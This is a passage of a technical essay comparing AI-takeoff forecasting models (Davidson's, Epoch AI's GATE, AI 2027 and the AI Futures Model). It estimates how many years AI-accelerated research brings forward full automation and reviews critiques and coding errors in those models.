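If the effective compute needed for full automation is fixed, a wider gap means AI starts to help earlier. Davidson varied the model's inputs and found that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years.

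Because of the ratio of 2.5, shortening takeoff by two years removes three years of savings. If going from 20% to 100% automation takes T years with AI's help, it would have taken 2.5T years without it, so AI saves 1.5T years. At the pace of the 12-year run, a gap of four orders of magnitude gives a takeoff of 4.8 years, and AI saves 7.2 years. Halving the gap shortens takeoff to 2.4 years but also reduces the savings to 3.6 years, so full automation comes 3.6 years later.

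The answer therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, which Davidson could place only between one and eight orders of magnitude. By the same arithmetic, a gap of one order of magnitude would save less than two years, and a gap of eight would save more than fourteen. The lower figure is probably still too high, because companies could cross most of a narrow gap by giving the largest training run more of the world's chips, leaving little time for AI's help to matter.

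The random simulations suggest a saving of less than seven years. Their median takeoff is 2.9 years, so at 1.5 years saved for each year of takeoff, AI would save a little over four years. The median takeoff is this short partly because Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already do more than it did, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The conversion from takeoff length to years saved is approximate, since in some simulations AI has already automated much of AI research before takeoff starts.

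### Five more years from running AI for longer

Davidson describes another effect that brings full automation forward, which is easy to add to the six years by mistake. An AI often does better with more computation while it works, for example by writing many answers and picking the best. OpenAI found that producing 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger.

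By the time anyone can afford a training run of 10^36 effective FLOP, there will be enough computing power, on Davidson's best-guess assumptions, to run about ten trillion copies of an AI that does all cognitive tasks. Companies could use some of that computing power to make up for a smaller training run. Davidson thinks this could cut the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including this tradeoff in the model brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

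These five years come from the extra running time, not from AI speeding up research. Extra running time lowers the training needed for full automation, and would do so even if humans did all the research, so it belongs in both the feedback-on and feedback-off runs. It may reduce the number of years pulled forward, because it shortens the period in which AI's help can save time.

### A re-run with newer inputs

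In early 2025, a forecaster ran the model again with two changes.

Under the original settings, effective compute in the largest training run grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later found that physical compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together make effective compute grow roughly 12-fold a year. Updating the growth rates moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

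The other change was an estimate that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The re-run kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. If systems trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP could already do 2.5% of tasks, full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP rather than 10^36. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028.

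The estimate of present automation has little evidence behind it. Its author considered anything from 1% to 10% defensible and relied partly on tests in which AI matched people given a few hours to do a research engineering task. Success on such tests does not directly measure the share of a researcher's work that AI can do. In a more aggressive scenario, AI could already do 10% of research tasks in 2024, and full automation arrived by the end of 2026.

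AI's help saves much less time in the re-run. The author judged that it would bring full automation forward by one to two years, and that full automation would arrive by about 2030 without it. The estimated saving is rough and probably too small, because the year-by-year scenarios came from a separate spreadsheet that left out AI's contribution to research until about a year before full automation.

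The 60% rule from the toy model gives a similar result. At 2.5-fold growth a year, effective compute takes ten years to rise by four orders of magnitude. AI would save six of those years, the same as Davidson's headline figure. At 12-fold growth, the same rise takes 3.7 years and AI saves 2.2. AI speeds up progress by the same factor in both cases, but it saves fewer years when human investment drives faster growth, because the rise would take less time without AI.

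Much of the six-year estimate therefore comes from the slow growth that Davidson assumed in 2023. If 12-fold growth continues until full automation, the model's better estimate is about two years. If spending on compute reaches a limit first, the remaining progress takes longer and AI's help saves more time. The re-run's author expected cost and energy constraints to slow growth in compute and algorithms by the early 2030s.

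### Limitations

The model assumes no delay between developing an AI and using it. As soon as a training run is large enough for AI to do a task, AI does it everywhere that enough chips are available. Davidson acknowledges that real delays would postpone AI's help and therefore full automation. He expects these delays to be short in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation than products sold to the public and don't depend on winning over customers who distrust AI.

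If researchers in the toy version of the 12-year run start using AI for each task one year after AI becomes able to do it, the stretch from 20% to 100% takes about 6.3 years instead of 4.8, and AI saves 5.7 years instead of 7.2. Delays matter most near the end, when AI's abilities are changing fastest and the AI in use is furthest behind the best available.

In the model, when AI takes over a task, everyone who did it also switches immediately to the remaining tasks. This is reasonable if AI takes over only part of a researcher's job, but less so if whole occupations disappear, because a chip tester cannot immediately become an algorithm designer.

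The model omits some inputs to AI development and includes others only roughly. It leaves out training data and practice environments, which could slow progress if they are hard to produce. It has no account of why companies invest, and assumes that growth rates change at "wake-up". It also assumes that AI improves smoothly, though Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. If such a jump took AI past most of the gap between partial and full automation, partial automation would have little time to bring full automation forward.

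The result also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. In the model, doubling research effort at a given moment multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. λ is normally 0.7, so progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast. One reviewer of the model lowered λ to 0.1, so that a doubling adds only 7%, and this delayed full automation by five years on the best-guess settings. The change nearly switches off AI's contribution to research, and the delay is close to Davidson's six years. But it also makes additional human researchers almost useless and leaves AI's effect on world output in place, so it does not properly test the model without AI feedback.

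After weighing these problems, Davidson expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, mainly because of delays in using AI and moving workers and the effort of gathering data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff of less than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because of possible jumps. The friction that lengthens takeoff here reduces the time AI saves, although a longer takeoff would normally mean a larger saving because it usually comes from a wider gap.

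## Epoch AI's GATE (2025): feedback through output and investment

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) keeps Davidson's link between the effective compute in the largest training run and the share of tasks AI can do. In Davidson's model, AI workers join the research staff, but in GATE they produce goods and services, and the extra output pays for more chips and more research. Epoch AI has not published a run with this feedback switched off, so GATE gives a date for full automation but no estimate of how many years the feedback brings that date forward.

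Full automation here means that AI can do every economically useful task, including physical ones, whereas Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks. GATE's definition is less demanding than it sounds, because the model contains no robots and software can replace a person at any task once there is enough effective compute. The definition also doesn't require enough computing power to replace everyone at once.

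### Three modules and a planner

The first module turns spending into effective compute. Money can buy chips, research into better chips, or research into better algorithms. Buying chips quickly is expensive. With the default settings in *GATE*, adding chips at a rate equal to the existing stock each year costs ten times what it would if fast expansion added no extra cost. Doubling the spending from there speeds up the expansion by only 28%.

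The second module converts effective compute into automation. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, and this share stays constant until capability reaches about 10^30.6 effective FLOP. It then rises by an equal amount with each order of magnitude and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Running an AI for longer can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, so full automation requires a largest training run of only 10^34. Compute not used for training powers "digital workers". Matching one person takes 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest.

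The third module combines people, digital workers and capital to produce world output. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit how much the other tasks can add to output.

Each year the imaginary planner decides how much of the output to consume and how to invest the rest, and divides the compute between training and digital workers. It tries to maximize the lifetime wellbeing of a typical household, which values earlier consumption more than later consumption. By default the planner knows in advance exactly how automation will unfold. A computer searches for the best plan by starting with a guess covering 160 years of decisions and adjusting it until household wellbeing stops improving.

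### The research equations

Both kinds of research follow a rule that Epoch AI adapted from the same 1995 Jones model that Kwa uses:

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S)

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H)

S is the efficiency of AI software, H is the computation a dollar of hardware performs in a year, and I is annual research spending. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ sets the strength of diminishing returns. Epoch AI chooses θ to match current growth. A further factor, left out here, slows progress as efficiency approaches a technical limit.

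| Default setting | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency, start of 2025 | 70% a year | 27.5% a year |
| Research spending, start of 2025 | $5 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Returns to research, λ/φ | 1.25 | 5.2 |
| Largest possible improvement | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |

The value of λ is low for two reasons. Epoch AI starts from an estimate of 0.4 for research labour, based on the development of the chess program Stockfish. It then multiplies this by 0.35 because research labour grows proportionally less than spending. Doubling the budget therefore buys about 27% more labour, which makes efficiency grow about 10% faster.

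Epoch AI has published two conflicting values of φ for software. The paper gives 0.32, which is 0.4 divided by 1.25. The parameters in Epoch AI's online documentation, shown in the table, imply 0.14 divided by 1.25, or about 0.11. After a tenfold gain in software efficiency, keeping growth at 70% a year would take about 1,500 times the original research budget if φ is 0.32 and about 50 times if it is 0.11.

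### AI workers in the economy, none in the laboratory

GATE's tasks cover the whole economy, and they affect only the production of output. Neither of its research equations contains the share of tasks AI can do, a number of AI workers or any experiment compute, and the paper's appendix of parameters has no setting for the automation of research. Epoch AI explains that it measured research by total investment to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes both GATE and Davidson's model as splitting software and hardware research into many tasks and then forecasting how many of them AI can do, but only Davidson's model does this.

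AI does contribute to research indirectly in GATE, because research spending comes out of economic output, which digital workers help produce. One could say that GATE automates research exactly as much as it automates everything else. Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, praised the model for showing better than earlier work how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories.

But this indirect effect is much weaker than the effect of adding AI workers to the research staff. Suppose unlimited AI labour takes over half of all tasks in an economy that previously had no AI, and people move to the other half. With capital unchanged, GATE's production function makes output about 3.1 times as large. If software research keeps its share of output, its budget grows by the same factor, and efficiency grows about 17% faster. With an optional setting that stops displaced workers from changing tasks,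 output only doubles and efficiency grows 10% faster. By contrast, automating half of research tasks in Davidson's model initially makes progress at least 1.6 times as fast.

Another reason GATE probably understates the effect is that λ stays constant within a run. The factor of 0.35 represents what Epoch AI calls price effects, presumably because part of a bigger budget goes to higher pay for scarce researchers. If AI could do the research, a bigger budget would buy more of it without bidding up salaries, and λ should rise towards 0.4. At 0.4, doubling the budget would make efficiency grow 32% faster instead of 10%. Users can change λ by hand, and Epoch AI suggests lowering it to represent human bottlenecks. If λ instead rose during a run with the share of tasks AI can do, GATE would have a research feedback that a modeller could switch off.

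### Settings that look like an off switch

Epoch AI built the "research wedge" for a different purpose, to account for companies spending less on research than a planner who counts its whole benefit. Companies spend less because they capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. The wedge makes the planner undervalue research. At its default of 8, each dollar of research spending counts as an eighth of a dollar. According to Epoch AI, the wedge as built also lowers the true returns. In that case, the starting budget for software research would produce growth of about 52% a year instead of 70%.

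That loss begins on the first day of the simulation, when AI can do only 10% of tasks and people do most of the work that pays for research. So a run with the wedge removes a great deal of progress that would have happened without any further automation. The paper describes a slightly different procedure, in which the planner makes a plan with the wrong beliefs and the simulation then applies the true returns. The loss then comes from smaller budgets, but they too are smaller from the start. (The paper's formula for the wedge also appears to have lost a factor of 1/8. As printed, it would make extra research look about six times as rewarding.)

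Lowering λ has the same problem. The online version of GATE takes the starting growth rate as given, so software would still begin at 70% a year, but extra spending would achieve less. If the planner raised the software research budget a hundredfold at the outset, software growth would be 1.9 times as fast with λ at 0.14 and 1.4 times as fast with λ at 0.07. This difference in progress would arise before AI could do any additional tasks, so it would again be unrelated to further automation.

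A better test would freeze AI's contribution at the 10% of tasks it does in 2025 and let output grow only as fast as people and capital allow. This would remove only GATE's feedback loop and keep the effect of human-funded research. It would measure the broader feedback through the economy, but not the effect of AI working in laboratories.

### What foresight does to the comparison

Even this test has a problem, because the planner invests long before automation pays off. According to Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE*, the planner in the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that major AI firms spent about $200 billion on compute in 2024. The extra investment adds little output at first, but the planner makes it because full automation will eventually be worth so much.

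If AI's contribution to output stays frozen and the planner knows it, the planner has no reason to train larger systems. The main use of training in GATE is to let AI do more tasks, which would add nothing to output in this case. Training stops and full automation never arrives, so the number of years pulled forward is infinite.

Alternatively, the modeller could force the planner to spend the same amounts on chips and research as in the feedback-on run, and to train on the same schedule. Both runs would then have the same algorithms, chips and training runs in every year, so full automation would arrive on the same date in both, and AI's help would appear to save no time.

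A compromise would keep the shares of output the same instead of the dollar amounts. The planner would choose the shares in the ordinary run, and the modeller would apply them to an economy in which AI's contribution stays frozen. Epoch AI already does something similar for the wedge, simulating a plan made under one set of assumptions under another. This comparison would measure how much AI-driven economic growth shortens the wait for full automation in a world that would invest heavily anyway. Davidson's run without automation also includes heavy investment, but in GATE investors would have to keep spending about a fifth of world output on AI for years even though it never delivered any growth.

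There is some reason to expect a small effect from such a run, because much of the investment comes before AI has raised output, and later increases in output speed up progress only slightly. Doubling the research budget adds 10% to the growth of efficiency, and doubling spending on chips adds less than 30% to an already rapid expansion. But output could far more than double in the last stretch before full automation, so only a simulation would settle how large the effect is.

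Another optional setting directly weakens the planner's foresight. The planner assigns probabilities to different ceilings on automation and rules out each one as AI passes it. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the planner initially gives a 50% chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks and a 20% chance that it will do all of them. The planner therefore invests less than in the default run, and automation comes more slowly. Comparing the two runs would measure how much confidence about the future speeds up automation, since AI raises output in both.

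### A date of 2034, and how far to trust it

With median parameters, GATE reaches full automation in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. That is six years earlier than in the default run of Davidson's model, even though GATE's effective compute requirement is slightly higher.

The date is not evidence of strong feedback. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP and has to reach about 10^34 in nine years. That is an increase of 8.3 orders of magnitude, or a little over eightfold a year. Recent growth of about 12-fold a year would get there in less than eight years if it continued. The hard part is paying for that growth. In GATE, the planner covers much of the early cost by giving up consumption, and AI's contribution to output helps later.

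Epoch AI has published some results with less favourable settings, but none of them isolates the feedback. The launch post reports that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world can accumulate enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes runs that combine the research wedge, uncertain investors and workers who cannot change tasks. Output still grows 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation. These results give the growth rate at a given level of automation, but not how long AI takes to reach that level.

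The economist Ben Golub, another reviewer, asked Epoch AI to show how different wedges change the model's paths, and expected that they could affect timelines greatly. Golub also doubted that research spending would necessarily fall short of the planner's. Companies racing for a monopoly might overinvest, in which case the wedge should raise research spending above the planner's level. Epoch AI says the settings that matter most include the returns to research, the effective compute needed for full automation, and the range over which automation rises. It planned a sensitivity analysis to measure their influence.

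Epoch AI advises against reading precise numbers from GATE. The results depend on the settings and are not Epoch AI's forecasts, and Epoch AI calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns. Some errors come from the solver. The model has more than forty parameters, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the solution method as "some clunky variant of gradient descent". The solver fails to find the best plan for some settings, so Epoch AI recommends changing the parameters slightly to check whether a surprising result persists.

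Solver errors are a particular problem when calculating years pulled forward. The default version moves in one-year steps, and if the solver missed the best plan in only one of the two runs, the error could easily be as large as the effect.

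## The AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025): a large effect that its authors later reduced

Unlike GATE, the AI 2027 timelines model represents AI's help with research as a single number, which a modeller can freeze or remove. The AI Futures Project published the model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. With the published settings, AI's help brings full automation forward by about three and a half years in a typical run. The developers later found two faults that exaggerated this help, and correcting both would roughly halve the time saved.

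Full automation here means the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic define it as a system that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for every research engineer it has. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

The model has two versions. The simpler one, which drew most of the later criticism, extends the trend in time horizons. The other forecasts when AI will master a set of research engineering tasks, then adds estimates of the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work.

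### The distance to a superhuman coder

The time-horizon version starts at 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time in early 2025. Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder is a horizon of ten years of working time on METR's tasks. He thinks six months would be enough on real projects, but METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its reference times come from people who are less expert and less familiar with the code than a company's own staff, so he sets the requirement higher. His 80% range runs from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median is a month and a half.

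Ten working years are 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, they take 73 months. Lifland gives a 45% chance to this exponential path and another 45% to a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months

The model assigns the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. Making the system fast and cheap enough adds four months, so the total is 41 months on the superexponential path and 77 on the exponential one. These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, before any speed-up from AI.

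Lifland expects superexponential growth because later doublings should be easier. Planning and correcting mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, and an AI that has learned those skills can use them on tasks of almost any length. This effect does not depend on AI helping researchers, so it belongs in both the feedback-on and the feedback-off run.

### The simulation, day by day

The program draws the uncertain inputs at random and then moves forward one day at a time. On each day it does four things:

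1. It divides the progress made so far by the total distance, which gives a fraction x between 0 and 1.
2. It calculates how many times faster AI makes algorithmic progress: research multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x.
3. It averages this with the growth of compute, which AI does not speed up: progress speed-up = (research multiplier + 1) / 2.
4. It adds that many days of progress to the total.

The research multiplier starts at 1.1, the median guess for AI's help in early 2025, and rises to 8.5, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder (Jurkovic's is 5.5). On the first day, one calendar day produces 1.05 days of progress. Halfway along, the research multiplier is 3.06 and overall progress is about twice as fast as in 2024. By the end, overall progress is 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

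If the superhuman coder has not arrived by then, the program also halves the human contribution to algorithmic progress from 2028 and the growth rate of compute from 2029. Halving the human contribution lowers a multiplier of 4 to 2 if AI's help multiplies what people do, or to 3.5 if it adds to what they do. The program uses the geometric mean of the two, about 2.65.

When the simulation reaches the required distance, the program subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better systems internally than the public ones METR tested. With every input at its median, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 on the superexponential path and in September 2028 on the exponential path, according to AI Futures (2025), the post that introduced the developers' next model.

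### How many years the multiplier saves

Nobody appears to have published dates for this version with the multiplier frozen at its 2025 value. In May 2025, Lifland ran it with no multiplier but presented the results as graphs, without stating the medians.

The table below is a hand calculation from the published medians, not output from the developers' program. The calculation starts on 1 April 2025 and includes the slowdowns of 2028 and 2029. The middle column uses a distance of 60 months. AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives this as roughly the median requirement across all three growth paths.

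| | Superexponential | Typical requirement | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, in months at the 2024 pace | 41 | 60 | 77 |
| Superhuman coder, multiplier rising to 8.5 | December 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| Superhuman coder, multiplier frozen at 1.1 | July 2028 | May 2031 | January 2034 |
| Years pulled forward | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 |

The dates with a rising multiplier are within about a month of the two dates the developers reported, so the hand calculation probably reproduces the program well.

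AI's help nearly halves the wait in the superexponential column. It saves far more time in the exponential column, mainly because of the slowdowns. The run with a rising multiplier finishes before compute growth slows in 2029. The frozen run still has 33 months of progress left at that point, which takes more than five years at about half the 2024 pace. Without the slowdowns, AI's help would save only 2.8 years in the exponential column.

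Two readers ran the published program for the more complex version with AI's help with research switched off. The median date moved about four years later in one run and a little over two years later in the other, from about the end of 2028 to March 2031. The readers presumably switched the help off in different ways, but the effect was large in both runs.

### Research that never gets harder

The model leaves out diminishing returns, so a lasting research multiplier of 2 permanently doubles the growth rate of software efficiency. The developers had not noticed this assumption.

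In May 2025 Lifland replaced the assumption with a rule from Davidson's model, under which each doubling of the total research effort to date produces the same amount of progress. Suppose efficiency doubles whenever this total doubles, and the total would double every year without AI. Starting from 100 units, researchers without AI would add 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. If AI permanently doubled their effort, they would add 200, 400, 800 and 1,600.

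| Year | Doublings of efficiency without AI | With doubled effort, Davidson's rule | With doubled effort, original AI 2027 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.22 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4.95 | 8 |

After four years, the doubled effort has put the field one year ahead of where it would have been. The original model puts it four years ahead, with the lead still growing. The actual error was smaller than in this example, because AI's help rises throughout the simulation instead of jumping at the start. Lifland found that correcting the error delayed the median arrival date of the superhuman coder by 13 months in the time-horizon version and eight months in the more complex one. No other change in the May update had a larger effect.

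### Too much help midway

The other fault was in how the research multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland meant to apply constant percentage growth only to the part above 1, which is what AI adds, but the program applied it to the whole multiplier. The intended rule was:

research multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × 75^x

Here 0.1 is what AI adds at the start, and 75 is the ratio of the 7.5 it adds at the end to that 0.1. Both rules give the same values at the two ends but differ widely in between:

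| Share of the distance covered | Research multiplier, as coded | Research multiplier, as intended | Progress speed-up, as coded | Progress speed-up, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 2.03 | 1.43 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 | 3.05 | 2.27 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

At the halfway point, a month's worth of progress takes about 15 days in the model as coded, but would take about 21 days in the model as intended. The developers found that correcting this error alone moves the median date nine months later. In the hand calculation, the correction reduces the number of years by which partial automation brings the date forward from 1.6 to 1.2 on the superexponential path, from 3.6 to 2.8 for the typical requirement, and from 5.3 to 4.0 on the exponential path.

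With the error corrected, the progress speed-up becomes 1 + 0.05 × 75^x, which is almost the same as Greenblatt's equation, which has 52 in place of 75. In a typical run of the corrected model, partial automation still saves more than Greenblatt's 1.6 years, mainly because growth in the model's inputs slows from 2028.

The model's developers now think even the intended rule looks optimistic. Lifland chose it on the intuition that doubling the percentage AI adds is about equally hard at every level, so that going from 10% to 20% takes as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. AI Futures says the coding error explains only half of the difference between the old model's midway speed-ups and the much lower ones in its successor, and the choice of curve explains the rest. If the true research multiplier halfway along were 1.4 instead of 1.87, overall progress at that point would be 1.2 times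 as fast as in 2024 instead of 1.43 times.

The starting value of 1.1 was also slightly too high. The program uses it as the gain over the pace of 2024, but AI Futures Notes estimates that AI was already making research 1.03 to 1.08 times as fast during that year, so the gain since then was smaller than 10%.

Subtracting the 13 months for diminishing returns from the corrected figure of 2.8 years leaves about 1.7 years for the typical requirement. This is rough, because the 13 months come from a shift in the median of many random runs and the subtraction assumes that the fix doesn't change the frozen run. The developers attribute about two years of their next model's later date to these faults in how they modeled AI's help. That is more than the help saves in the superexponential column, probably because compute and staff also grow more slowly in the next model, so any loss of help causes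 a longer delay.

### titotal's critique

A long critique in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal led to the discovery of the coding error. Titotal ran the model's formula backwards from 2025. If the multiplier grows by a constant percentage and was 1.1 in 2025, it must have been below 1 a few months earlier, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. In 2022 the overall pace would have been about 0.6 times that of 2024. The formula therefore contradicted Jurkovic's own guess that AI tools were already speeding up research in those years.

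titotal concluded that the formula had no justification. Raising the starting value could not have rescued it, since a multiplier that grew at a constant percentage rate from 1 in 2022 to 1.1 in 2025 would reach only about 1.3 after another five years of progress at the 2024 pace.

The developers accepted the point about the past, traced it to the coding error and paid titotal $500. The intended rule can never give a value below 1, and it fits reasonably well with estimates that six people, including Lifland and Jurkovic, made of how much earlier models had helped research. But those estimates are guesses by people close to the project, so the check shows only that the rule now matches its developers' views about the past. It gives little support to the steep rise that the rule predicts for the future, where nearly all of the saving occurs.

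Another complaint was that the "exponential" path isn't exponential in calendar time, because AI's help makes growth faster than exponential. The developers agreed that this could confuse readers and added a note that the label describes growth without AI's help.

They rejected titotal's broader conclusion that the model was too poorly founded to guide decisions, arguing that people who must plan around AI do better with a flawed explicit model than with intuition alone. The corrections, together with other fixes, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

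### Amdahl's law and the size of the multiplier

Other critics doubted that AI could ever speed up research as much as the scenario claims. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives research multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 for the milestones that follow the superhuman coder. One critic applied Amdahl's law to these figures. If AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is hardly better than people at ten of them, those ten make up at least 1% of the work. Research can then go at most about 100 times as fast, however good AI is at everything else.

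A defender of the scenario replied that its later milestones rule this situation out by definition. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people at every activity that could slow research down, while running 30 times as fast. Even the ten slowest activities would then take a thirtieth of the time, so the ceiling would rise from 100 to about 3,000. The critic answered that speed doesn't help where AI does a task badly, since many fast systems that choose poor experiments may be worth little. The defender agreed that the scenario's multipliers were too high, but for other reasons.

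The reply works for AI that can do everything, but the number of years pulled forward depends on AI that can do only part of the work. A superhuman coder is only guaranteed to be good at coding. If people did all the other work at their usual speed, coding would have to take up at least 88% of research time for the multiplier to reach 8.5. Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this limit partly by expecting the first superhuman coder to be at least as good as a typical researcher at choosing experiments, though their definition doesn't require it.

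If coding instead took up half of research time and AI helped with nothing else, the multiplier could not exceed 2. On the superexponential path, with the coding error corrected, AI would then bring the superhuman coder forward by about six months instead of 14. A smaller cut in the multiplier, from Lifland's 8.5 to Jurkovic's 5.5, delays the superhuman coder by only about two months.

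## The AI Futures Model (December 2025): a smaller effect before coding is automated

The AI 2027 timelines model drew a curve between two guesses about how much AI helps research. Its successor, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, calculates this from the share of coding AI can do. With Lifland's median settings, a superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, almost five years later than in the old model. The developers attribute about two of those years to a weaker effect of automation on research. That figure compares the two models and doesn't measure how far partial automation brings the superhuman coder forward in the new one. A rough calculation from the new model's equations puts that at between nine months and a little over two years.

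Full automation here means reaching the automated coder milestone. In the developers' 2026 wording, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using such a system for coding. People might still decide which experiments to run. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in "research taste" (skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them) and makes human researchers obsolete.

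### From effective compute to faster research

The loop starts with growth in effective compute, which lengthens the time horizon and lets AI do a larger share of coding tasks. In the original version, a forecaster extends METR's time-horizon trend and guesses what horizon an automated coder would need. Together, the extended trend and the guess determine the effective compute at which coding becomes fully automated.

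On the way there, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a version of the curve with an upper limit above 100%. The developers consider a limit of exactly 100% unrealistic because it would always leave some important tasks to people.

AI and human coders together supply coding labour, L. The model uses the same kind of function as Davidson to combine coding tasks, so the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating the others. Adding coders in parallel also has diminishing returns, so the model uses the square root of L, and four times the labour counts as only twice as much.

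Coding labour then combines with experiment compute, C, to give experiment throughput, X:

X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1−α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The median ρ is slightly negative, so compute and labour substitute for each other almost, but not quite, well enough to avoid a bottleneck. Davidson's value of −0.5 for combining tasks allows considerably less substitution.

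Research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, T. It raises software efficiency, S, by the rule that Kwa also uses, with β again setting the strength of diminishing returns:

rate of change of S = T × X × S^(1−β)

Better software raises effective compute, AI can do more of the coding, and the loop repeats.

The table shows the effect of extra coding labour when compute and taste stay the same. It weights labour and compute equally, purely for illustration, and the last column assumes that software accounts for half of overall progress.

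| Coding labour | Experiment throughput | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.19x | 1.09x |
| 10x | 1.73x | 1.37x |
| 32x | 2.24x | 1.62x |
| 100x | 2.86x | 1.93x |

These speed-ups are small compared with those in the AI 2027 model, where a superhuman coder makes algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, 32 times the coding labour, the median figure for an automated coder in the August version, multiplies throughput by only 2.24. Most of the remaining acceleration has to come from taste. The December settings assume that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher does. Multiplying 2.24 by 3.7 gives 8.3, close to the AI 2027 model's 8.5, but AI with taste that good would already be a superhuman AI researcher.

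The choice of ρ has some recent support. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without hitting a compute bottleneck. If so, the strongest bottleneck views that economists have defended are wrong. Davidson adds that bottlenecks could still appear later, a view Davidson always found more plausible.

Tadepalli points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more valuable, so a company has good reason to buy more experiment compute. Some of the growth in compute is then an indirect result of AI's help. The AI Futures Model takes compute growth as an input, so it leaves out this part of the feedback, and switching off automation alone would leave the extra compute in place.

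### Where the five-year delay comes from

AI Futures traces the change in the superhuman coder's date, from January 2027 to December 2031, to four sources:

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker effect of automation on research | about 2 years |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | about 1 year |

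The two years attributed to automation reflect diminishing returns and lower speed-ups on the way to a superhuman coder. Of the time attributed to parameters, about 0.6 years arose because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old median settings implied. The developers note that they looked only at the 80% success rate. The comparison therefore leaves out the strong performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 50%.

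The old model gives a date of January 2027 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if they grow exponentially. Counting from the later date would cut the total delay to three and a quarter years. The developers prefer to count from January 2027 because the new model's median settings also include faster-than-exponential growth.

The two years in the top row are the amount by which automation's effect fell from the old model to the new one, not the total time that automation saves. The difference would be two years if the time saved fell from three years to one, or from five to three.

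Subtracting the two years from an estimate for the old model doesn't work either. The hand calculation for the AI 2027 model gave a saving of 1.6 years on the faster-than-exponential path, so the subtraction would give a negative saving, which is impossible in both models. The four changes also interact, so the size of each one's effect probably depends on the order in which the developers made them.

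Some of the year attributed to experiment compute may also need to be counted under automation. In the old model, labour was the only input to software progress. When half of the work depends on chips that AI can't supply, a given amount of AI labour achieves less.

### What switching off the feedback would change

To calibrate the model, the program already simulates a "human-only" path in which AI contributes nothing to research, which is close to a run with the feedback turned off. The August notes from the AI Futures Project describe this path but give no dates for it, so the number of years by which partial automation brings forward full automation has to be inferred.

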